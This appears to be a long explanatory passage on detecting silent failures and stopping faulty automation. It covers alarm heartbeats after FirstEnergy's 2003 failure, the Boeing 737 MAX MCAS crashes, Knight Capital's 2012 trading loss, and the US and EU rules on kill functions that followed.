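A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends regularly to show that it is working, and its absence raises an alarm. It has to come from the part of the program that does the work. If a separate timer inside FirstEnergy's alarm software had sent the beats, they could have continued throughout the infinite loop, just as every process was still running when checked at 3:08. It is safer for the program to send a beat only after it has taken a new reading, compared it with its limits and finished.

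A watchdog timer responds when a program stops signalling that it is running. The timer counts down towards zero, and the program must keep resetting it. If the program stalls, the count runs out and the watchdog restarts the program or puts the equipment in a safe state. Restarting helps only if it clears the fault. FirstEnergy's automatic switch to the backup transferred the fault as well, so a watchdog should start the program from a clean state and alert the operators to what it has done.

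Stale-data marks show operators when a reading is old. The system stores the time of each measurement, and the display marks the number, for example by turning it grey, when it is older than a set limit. The time has to come from the instrument in the field, because if the display uses the time of its last screen redraw, a frozen reading will always look current. With a correct time stamp, operators can also tell a steady voltage from a dead link, which they could not do from FirstEnergy's flat chart lines.

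None of these methods proves that an alarm will reach an operator. To check this, engineers send a test alarm through the whole path, from a simulated fault at a substation to the sound in the control room. The IT staff could have done this at 3:08 and would have found that nothing arrived. A silent failure can last until the next test, so more frequent tests shorten it. If an alarm system fails once a year on average, at a random time, monthly tests leave it out of service for about 15 days a year, or 4 percent of the time. Testing every 12 hours reduces that to about six hours a year.

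Test alarms also find faults that a heartbeat misses. Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties* describes a 2017 case at SPP, a grid coordinator, in which a database fault corrupted the alarm settings for certain facilities. An alarm program in that condition can send normal heartbeats while failing to raise alarms for part of the grid.

Finally, whatever monitors the alarm system must not fail along with it. It needs its own computer, power supply and way of reaching people. When Google Cloud had a worldwide outage in June 2025, the company could not post its first notice for about an hour because its public status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed. According to Google's account, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, some customers' monitoring failed too. Google Cloud (2026) reported that an outage in Oregon in August 2026 degraded the monitoring service it sells to customers,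 but that its internal monitoring still alerted its engineers.

### Choosing a heartbeat interval

Engineers start with the time available to act when they choose the time between beats, *h*, and the number of consecutive missed beats that sets off an alarm, *n*. After losing Harding–Chamberlin, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the industry's rules to reduce the load on its lines so that no further single failure would overload one. Suppose the alarm software fails just before such a loss, and the operators need five minutes to confirm the failure and start checking screens by hand, ten to find the lost line, and ten to cut the load. That leaves five minutes to detect that the alarms have failed.

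In the worst case, the software dies just after sending a beat, so detection takes:

*n* × *h*

Short intervals and low thresholds detect a failure sooner but cause more false alarms. If the network loses each beat independently with probability *q*, the expected number of false alarms per year is roughly:

(31,536,000 / *h*) × *qⁿ*

where *h* is in seconds and 31,536,000 is the number of seconds in a year. Suppose the network loses one beat in 1,000. Suppose also that it restarts once a month and loses every beat for 90 seconds, which breaks the assumption of independence. The engineers will tolerate one false alarm a year.

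| Time between beats | Missed beats before alarm | Slowest detection | False alarms a year, random losses | False alarms a year, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1 | 1 minute | 526 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 2 minutes | 0.5 | 6 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 30 seconds | 0.003 | 12 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 2.5 minutes | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 10 minutes | Almost 0 | 0 |

An alarm triggered by a single missed heartbeat would produce hundreds of false alarms for each real failure, and operators would learn to ignore it. Waiting for three missed beats, ten seconds apart, would almost eliminate random false alarms, but every network restart would still trigger one. Waiting for ten beats a minute apart would take ten minutes, twice the time available. Waiting for five beats 30 seconds apart would keep false alarms rare and take two and a half minutes, half the time available. In 2003,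 such a monitor would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators by about 2:17 p.m., about 48 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed.

### New rules for the grid

GE sent a patch to every XA/21 customer in the autumn of 2003. FirstEnergy had already decided to replace its XA/21 system, and an order quoted in ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) required the company to install all the fixes needed for reliable operation until the system was replaced.

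The Task Force wanted reliability rules to become mandatory, with substantial penalties. In 2005 Congress passed a law that allowed this, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. A specific rule on failed alarm systems took much longer. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) shows that the organisation was still drafting the rule in December 2015 and planned for it to take effect 18 months after regulators approved it. It therefore could not have bound grid operators before mid-2017, nearly 14 years after the blackout.

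NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply with demand to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators. Paging only the IT department, as FirstEnergy's servers did, would not meet this requirement. The requirement sets no time limit for the notice.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples of such monitors. It also says that companies must have criteria for spotting bad data, which may include readings unchanged for a set time, and must show data quality to operators, for example with colour codes. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor. NERC removed the word for clarity and now allows the monitor to be part of the same software, as long as the two do not fail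 together. That may be cheaper, but the company must then prove that one failure will not disable both. The failure at FirstEnergy, which spread from one program to two servers, suggests that this is hard to prove.

### A healthy reading in London

A Google data centre in London lost power on 20 October 2026 because of a similar weakness. It had two connections to the electricity grid, A and B, and generators in case both failed. Batteries could carry the load for about five minutes while the generators started. That morning, the breaker on B was open for repairs. At 6:53 a.m. an underground cable fault cut off A.

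According to Google Cloud (2026), the controllers should then have started the generators. They did not, because their voltage sensors were on the grid's side of the breakers and still showed B as live, although no power could pass through it. A standby controller did not help, because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. Staff tried to switch the load to another supply remotely, but the system blocked them because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out, and servers lost power at 7:00. Most customers' services were not back until 1:08 p.m.

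The data centre had two controllers but only one way of detecting a power failure. Because the sensors were working, a heartbeat from them would not have revealed the problem, but a test that actually cut the active supply while B's breaker was open would have. Google now has the controllers check the breaker's position as well as the voltage, and has tested the generators by cutting the supply and transferring the full load to them. On-site staff practise the manual procedure twice a shift.

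The outage also exposed delays in Google's own software. Some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin switching to working equipment because the notices that should have triggered the switch arrived late.

### Who monitors the monitor?

In practice, adding more of Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms" soon stops being useful, even though each heartbeat monitor can also fail silently and so seems to need a monitor of its own. Suppose an alarm system is silently dead 1 percent of the time, and so is its monitor. If they fail independently, both are dead only 0.01 percent of the time. But if one in ten of the alarm system's failures also disables the monitor, perhaps because they share a power supply, both are dead at least 0.1 percent of the time. Moving the monitor to a different power supply would reduce that figure more than adding a second monitor on the same one.

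Two monitors can also watch each other, with each reporting if the other goes silent. This removes the need for a third monitor to watch them, although a shared fault can still disable both.

Engineers can also build the last device so that its own failure sounds an alarm. In a simple design, each heartbeat keeps a relay energised for a few minutes. If the heartbeats stop, the relay releases and connects a battery to a horn. The horn sounds if the software stalls, the network fails, somebody cuts the wire or the monitor loses power. The device is simple enough for engineers to check nearly every way it can fail, which they cannot do with a million lines of code.

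A stuck relay or a flat battery can still keep the horn silent, so somebody has to test it on a schedule. People test a horn more reliably than they watch for rare faults, because they press a button and expect a sound within seconds. They can also forget the test, so it belongs on the checklist that each shift signs before handing over.

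## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation the crew did not know about

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within minutes of take-off: Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, who had received no alarms, the pilots received several at once, but none identified MCAS. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not mention it either.

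### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. Boeing found during design that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter this at medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

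MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabilizer called elevators. They also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the whole stabilizer so that the nose stays where they want it without a steady pull or push. They normally trim with electric switches on the control wheel, but can also turn a trim wheel beside their seats by hand.

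The function worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were fully retracted. An activation could last nine or ten seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first one moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17. This was 15 percent of the whole range but more than half of the remaining nose-down travel. A second activation of the same size would have moved the stabilizer to 0.

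A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains that two flight control computers alternated between flights, and each used the vane on its own side.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches. MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the vane still showed a high angle. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. On other 737s, pulling the column back also stops automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling it up.

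A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it operated only far outside normal flight. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737. The technical reason holds only while the sensor works, because a false high reading from the angle vane can activate MCAS during an ordinary climb.

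### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane with one that read about 21 degrees too high. He did not record the readings from the installation test, and the photographs he later gave investigators as evidence of the test did not show what he claimed.

The fault appeared on the next flight, to Jakarta. After several activations, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the two cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and flew the rest of the way using the trim wheel. The crew's entry in the maintenance log listed a warning light and disagreements in the speed and altitude readings, but not the automatic trim. Engineers cleaned and tested other parts and released the aircraft.

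Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the next morning with a different crew. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. The left and right instruments showed different speeds and then different altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. Pilots are supposed to know its first steps by heart, but the first officer did not perform them.

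At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but nothing they said on the cockpit recording suggests that they knew this. At 6:25:27, with the flaps retracted once more, MCAS resumed. It activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. While the captain was flying, he countered each activation with his trim switches.

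Meanwhile, the first officer had taken more than a minute to find the checklist, which could not have helped much. One step required a stable, trimmed aircraft, which the crew did not have. The same step told them to distrust an airspeed that was wrong by more than 20 knots, but their two airspeed readings differed by only about 15. Air traffic controllers also gave the crew eight heading changes, because the crew had reported a flight control problem without declaring an emergency.

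At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The next MCAS activation moved the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trimmed for one second, which recovered a tenth of a unit. He kept pulling the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force, but his short presses of the trim switch were not enough to offset MCAS. The stabilizer reached 0.3 units, and the recording ended one minute after he said "I have control."

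### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The times below are local, converted from those in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The left vane fails just after take-off and soon reads 74.5 degrees, while the right reads about 15. The captain's stick shaker starts |
| 8:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the crew's third attempt |
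| 8:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 8:40:00 | The flaps are up, and MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds |
| 8:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS activates again; the captain trims up for nine seconds |
| 8:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew cut power to the trim motor, with the stabilizer at 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer does not move |
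| 8:41:21 | The overspeed warning starts at 340 knots |
| 8:41:47 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it is not working |
| 8:43:11 | The crew have turned the power back on, and they trim up twice, briefly |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS activates and moves the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 8:43:44 | The recordings end |

For the two and a half minutes that the power was off, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and dropped when only one did. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the speed rose to between 360 and 375 knots. After the last activation, the aircraft went into a dive from which the pilots could not recover.

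### Seeing MCAS, identifying it and stopping it

These crews had three separate problems, and fixing one would not have solved the others. First, no light or message showed that MCAS was active. The trim wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves, so the pilots could in principle see the movement. But an older function that adjusts the trim to keep the speed steady also turns the wheels during normal climbs, so pilots had little reason to treat a turning wheel as a fault.

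The crews also could not easily see that the vane had failed. Boeing's certified design included an AOA DISAGREE message that was meant to appear when the two vanes gave different readings. By mistake, the software displayed it only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next software update. KNKT concluded that the missing message had also hindered the engineers. If the crew of the previous flight had seen it, they would probably have reported it, and the repair procedure for that message would have led the engineers to the faulty vane.

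A pilot who noticed the trim moving still had to work out which system was responsible. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a known failure whose checklist tells them to use the cutout switches. But it had based that expectation on *continuous* unwanted trim, whereas MCAS stopped after some seconds and whenever a pilot pressed the trim switches. It would have seemed to the Lion Air captain that each press worked. The Ethiopian crew were better informed, because the FAA had responded to the first crash with an expanded checklist that described the effects of a faulty vane. Their first officer suggested the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first activation.

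The Ethiopian flight shows most clearly that having a stop control is different from being able to use it. The cutout switches worked, since the third MCAS command had no effect. However, they left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, half its value before MCAS began, and disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the crew could move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand. At high speed, air presses hard on the tail, and pulling back on the column makes the wheel even harder to turn. The earlier Lion Air crew had managed with the wheel, so it was usable in some conditions.

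The crew could have avoided this by trimming back to neutral electrically before they cut the power. But with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' trim switches did, so undoing an activation took longer than the activation itself. Cutting the power therefore worked well only if the crew first diagnosed the fault quickly and trimmed fully, all while holding up the nose. Otherwise, it stopped MCAS without putting the aircraft in a safe state. A switch that disconnected only the automatic trim would have let the crew stop MCAS first and then correct the trim with the motor.

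### The assumption of immediate action

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" for failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the unwanted trim, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedures they had memorised. It also assumed that this would take no exceptional skill or strength.

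When pilots tested the failure in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate a faulty vane, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings about speed or altitude. They had one problem to deal with, whereas the crews in the accidents first had to decide which of several warnings mattered most, as did the operators at Milford Haven.

Flight recorder data show that the Lion Air captain began trimming the nose up 11 seconds after the first activation started, and the Ethiopian captain after 14 seconds. The House committee reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

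A certification test that measured only how soon pilots reacted could have passed the responses of both the Lion Air and Ethiopian captains. The Lion Air captain responded to later MCAS activations within seconds, but he could have kept doing so without finding the cause. The Ethiopian captain responded to the first activation by trimming for two seconds, which reversed less than a tenth of the trim change MCAS had made.

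The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for multiple alerts. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a "gap" between the assumptions and the experience of real crews. Regulators already knew of this gap. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

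### Feedback and mode confusion

Nearly 30 years before the crashes, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1990) argued in *The "problem" of automation* that such accidents were caused by poor feedback, rather than by too much automation, as people often claimed. He thought automation was intelligent enough to take over people's work, but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a human colleague would. A first officer who kept trimming the nose down, for example, would soon have to explain why. Norman thought designers should make automation either less or more intelligent, assume that errors will happen, and give people continual feedback.

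MCAS fits this description well. It could overpower a pilot's pull on the column, but it had no way to check its only sensor or report what it was doing. Either of Norman's remedies might have helped. Designers could have made MCAS weak enough that pilots could always overpower it, or had it compare both angle-of-attack vanes and report a disagreement.

The comparison with a human colleague has limits, though, because people can also fail to say what they are doing. The Lion Air captain had learned from experience that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim, but he handed over control without mentioning it. KNKT could not determine whether he was too busy, was unaware of how much he was trimming, or thought the need was obvious. People under a heavy workload stop giving feedback, so a designer cannot rely on one pilot to tell the other what the instruments do not show.

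In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a related problem called mode confusion, in which pilots do not know what the automation is doing, why, or what it will do next. They found it especially likely when a system changes its behaviour without a command from the pilot, for example because a sensor reading has crossed a limit. MCAS switched itself on in this way, but mode confusion usually involves a system that pilots know about and have lost track of. The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have learned its mode by watching their displays more closely.

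The Ethiopian flight included more typical examples of automation that the crew could not easily follow. Shortly after take-off, the faulty vane made the autopilot calculate a minimum speed above the aircraft's actual speed, so it lowered the nose to accelerate, and the crew could not see why. Later, the automatic throttle stopped receiving valid commands because the left and right speed readings disagreed. No alert sounded, and the only sign was that a small display still read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1". The pilots would have had to notice this missing change while they were both pulling on the control column.

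### How much depended on the crews

The two investigations gave different weight to the pilots' performance, which KNKT examined closely. Instructors had noted several times that the Lion Air first officer had trouble handling the aircraft, and once that he had misidentified a checklist. According to his records, the captain needed to improve his teamwork. On the accident flight, the two men worked on separate tasks and did not form a common view of the problem.

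The Ethiopian report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a faulty angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of the report. It said the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, a criticism the NTSB (2023) repeated a month later. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater part. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former NTSB member John Lauber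 says investigators should have explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

There is a good case for this criticism. The Ethiopian crew made the trim wheel harder to turn by leaving the engines near take-off power after the overspeed warning. They also turned the trim motor back on, although the FAA had told crews in an expanded checklist to leave it off for the rest of the flight. One of the three crews who faced a faulty vane landed safely, and better training would probably have improved the chances of the other two.

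But the certification rules required that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Both airlines' pilots held valid licences, and the Lion Air first officer had passed a proficiency check two months before the crash. If passing the usual checks did not prepare pilots for this failure, Boeing could not safely assume that they would handle it. The crew that switched the trim motor back on also more likely did so because the trim wheel would not turn than because they failed to read a checklist. The NTSB's position that investigators should study why crews make mistakes is compatible with its position that designers should limit the damage those mistakes cause.

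### The changes before the aircraft flew again

Boeing described its planned software changes in an October 2019 statement on the Lion Air report. In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft return to service on condition that airlines installed the new software, restored the missing alert, and trained their pilots in a simulator.

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS works only if both vanes agree | One faulty sensor could activate it |
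| It activates once, without repeating | Pilots had to keep countering it |
| Pilots can always override it with the column | Stopping it did not restore control |
| AOA DISAGREE appears on every aircraft | Crews and engineers could not see that a vane had failed |
| Manuals and training cover MCAS | Pilots could not identify what was moving the trim |

The limit on MCAS's authority probably matters most if the other measures fail. Even a crew who misdiagnose the problem can now hold the nose up while they work it out, so stopping MCAS no longer depends on a fast and correct diagnosis. The trim wheel is still hard to turn at high speed, but the changes make it much less likely that a crew will have to rely on it because of MCAS.

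The computers can detect that the two vanes' readings differ, but they cannot tell from the vanes alone which one is right. They can safely switch off MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it, but they cannot safely switch off a stall warning, because it might be true. A failed vane can therefore still set off a stick shaker and cause conflicting speed readings. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that would help pilots identify the most urgent action when there are several alerts, and then to require such systems on airliners.

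## Knight Capital: stopping a fast automated trader

The pilots of the 737 MAX could switch off the trim motor, but if they did so before correcting the trim, they could barely control the aircraft. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, could have stopped a faulty trading system more simply, by disconnecting it from the market. They had no guidance on when to do that, so they tried to repair the system while it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it made millions of unintended trades, which cost Knight more than $460 million.

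Most of the detail comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent each one to exchanges and other trading venues as one or more "child" orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, SMARS might send five child orders for 200 shares each and then stop.

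SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function handled an order. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

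When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 trades per order.

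The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Milford Haven had the same kind of gap, a missing mass balance.

### What the staff could see

Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning in which it could have fixed the fault before it caused any losses. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years and an error saying it was disabled would not have seemed urgent. By the refineries' definition, the e-mails should have been alarms, because staff needed to respond by 9:30.

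Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alert when the account exceeded it, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

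### The failed rollback

In one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. A rollback like this, which returns a program to its previous version after an update goes wrong, is usually sensible because the previous version is known to work. But Knight's previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so orders that reached those seven servers now started Power Peg there too.

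The old code had presumably been harmless in July because no orders carried the flag. Removing the new code restored the old software while flagged orders were still arriving. To roll back safely, Knight would first have had to stop those orders, and by then it could just as well have disconnected the router.

An invented example shows how much a bad rollback can add to unintended trading. Suppose each server running Power Peg does the same amount of unintended trading per minute. If one server runs it for 45 minutes, the total is 45 server-minutes. If staff remove the new code from the other seven after 20 minutes, all eight run Power Peg for the remaining 25 minutes, and the total is 20 + (8 × 25) = 220 server-minutes, nearly five times as much.

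### Harm before the stop

If a system does harm at a steady rate, the total harm before somebody stops it is:

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million per minute ($460 million / 45 minutes), or about $170,000 per second. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but staff spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and trying repairs. A louder alert after 9:30 might therefore have achieved little without a rule for disconnecting. The SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

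An automatic limit removes the time to decide. If the limit is on the size of the position, it also makes detection faster when the fault is faster. Let *g* be the rate at which the unwanted position grows, *P* the limit, *a* the time between reaching the limit and the last trade, and *f* the fraction of the position that the firm eventually loses. The position reaches the limit after *P* / *g* seconds, and the loss is:

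*f* × *g* × (*P* / *g* + *a*) = *f* × (*P* + *g* × *a*)

A fault that trades twice as fast loses twice as much if a person takes the same time to stop it. With an automatic position limit, the extra speed affects only the last term, which is small if the system stops quickly.

Knight ended with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. The total of $6.65 billion grew by an average of $2.5 million per second, and Knight lost 6.9 percent of it. At that speed, the total would have reached Knight's own $2 million limit in less than a second. The table compares several ways of stopping. Its response times and limits are illustrative, except for the $2 million limit and the figures for the actual event.

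| Stop | Detect | Decide | Act | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | About 45 minutes in all | | | $460 million |
| Person watching a screen without alerts | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | $164 million |
| Person with an alert and a clear rule | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | $13 million |
| Automatic limit on position, $72 million | 29 seconds | None | 1 second | $5 million |
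| Automatic limit of 100 trades per customer order | 14 seconds | None | 1 second | $2.6 million |
| Automatic limit on position, $2 million | 0.8 seconds | None | 1 second | $0.3 million |

The fifth row assumes that all 212 orders ran at once, each producing about seven trades a second.

These losses are rough estimates, because the average rate doesn't show any increase after the rollback. A small position is also cheaper to sell than a huge one, so stopping early would probably have cost Knight less than the table shows. Even if every figure were wrong by a factor of three, the automatic limits would still have saved Knight most of its money.

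Automatic limits can also stop legitimate trading. The $2 million limit might have done so on ordinary days, because the account held positions from several sources. A firm can calculate a position limit from the loss it is willing to accept. If that loss is $5 million and the firm expects to lose 6.9 percent of an unwanted position, the limit should be $5 million / 0.069, or about $72 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns triggered by losses for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not applied the idea to SMARS.

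### Limits at the firm, the exchange and the market

Brokers and exchanges now use several layers of controls. Pre-trade limits check an order before it leaves the firm. A kill function cancels orders still waiting at an exchange. Exchanges have their own controls, including limits on how many orders a member can send per second. Market-wide circuit breakers restrict or halt trading when prices fall sharply.

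These controls use different information. Only the firm knows what its customers asked for, while an exchange sees the orders that each member sends to it, and a market-wide breaker responds to prices. Knight's trades would have looked very different to each of them:

| Control | What it measures | How Knight's trading would have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of each order | One order at a time | Probably ordinary |
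| Check of total trades against the parent order | Shares traded and shares requested | Wrong once the first customer's order was complete |
| Limit on the firm's position | Shares held and orders outstanding | Over $2 million within a second or so |
| Exchange limit on orders per second | One member's orders at that exchange | Possibly ordinary for so large a firm |
| Exchange control on a stock's price | Price moves in one stock | Unusual in at least 37 stocks |
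| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall in the whole market | Probably ordinary, since purchases and sales nearly balanced |

The 37 stocks are those whose price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. Knight had a price control that kept an order's limit price within 9.5 percent of the best market price. The control did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction.

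### The American rule

Knight broke a rule that was less than two years old. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others that access. The rule requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

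In its review, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, the certificate did not state that the controls complied.

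The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so the loss probably deterred other firms more than the fine did.

The rule is still in force. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, summarises problems found in recent examinations. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, one problem was that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits. A limit that is far too high satisfies a checklist but would stop a runaway system only after a very large loss.

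### The European kill function

EU law is more specific about how a firm must be able to stop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately at every venue. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential to risk management and orderly markets in its guidance *Kill functionality* (2017). The duty to have this function has applied since 3 January 2018, according to the European Commission's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

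Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the faulty servers would have kept sending new ones. The regulation also requires a firm to limit repeated executions of a strategy, and the system must disable itself at that limit until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also set price, size and message limits and have a designated person review material changes before they go live. Its monitoring must generate alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, five seconds of trading would have created about $12 million of unwanted positions and a loss of $850,000, so the alert is useful mainly as a supplement to the automatic limits.

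A companion text to the regulation requires exchanges to have similar powers. In the version published by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, trading venues must limit each member's orders per second and be able to suspend a member or cancel its unexecuted orders. An exchange can therefore act when a firm has lost control of its system.

After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, regulators examined how firms applied these controls and found that practice varied and was not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in response, distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. Firms must have hard blocks, and the briefing strongly recommends soft ones. The distinction matters because a trader who often sees harmless warnings may learn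 to dismiss them, as hospital staff do with alarms.

The guidance also covers almost exactly what went wrong with Power Peg. ESMA says that checking each child order separately is not enough, and expects firms to compare the running total with the parent order so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. It expects firms to test their limits before use, after major changes and after any incident that suggests a limit is not working. Firms should also take account of trading signals generated by AI, although the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

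### After the trading stops

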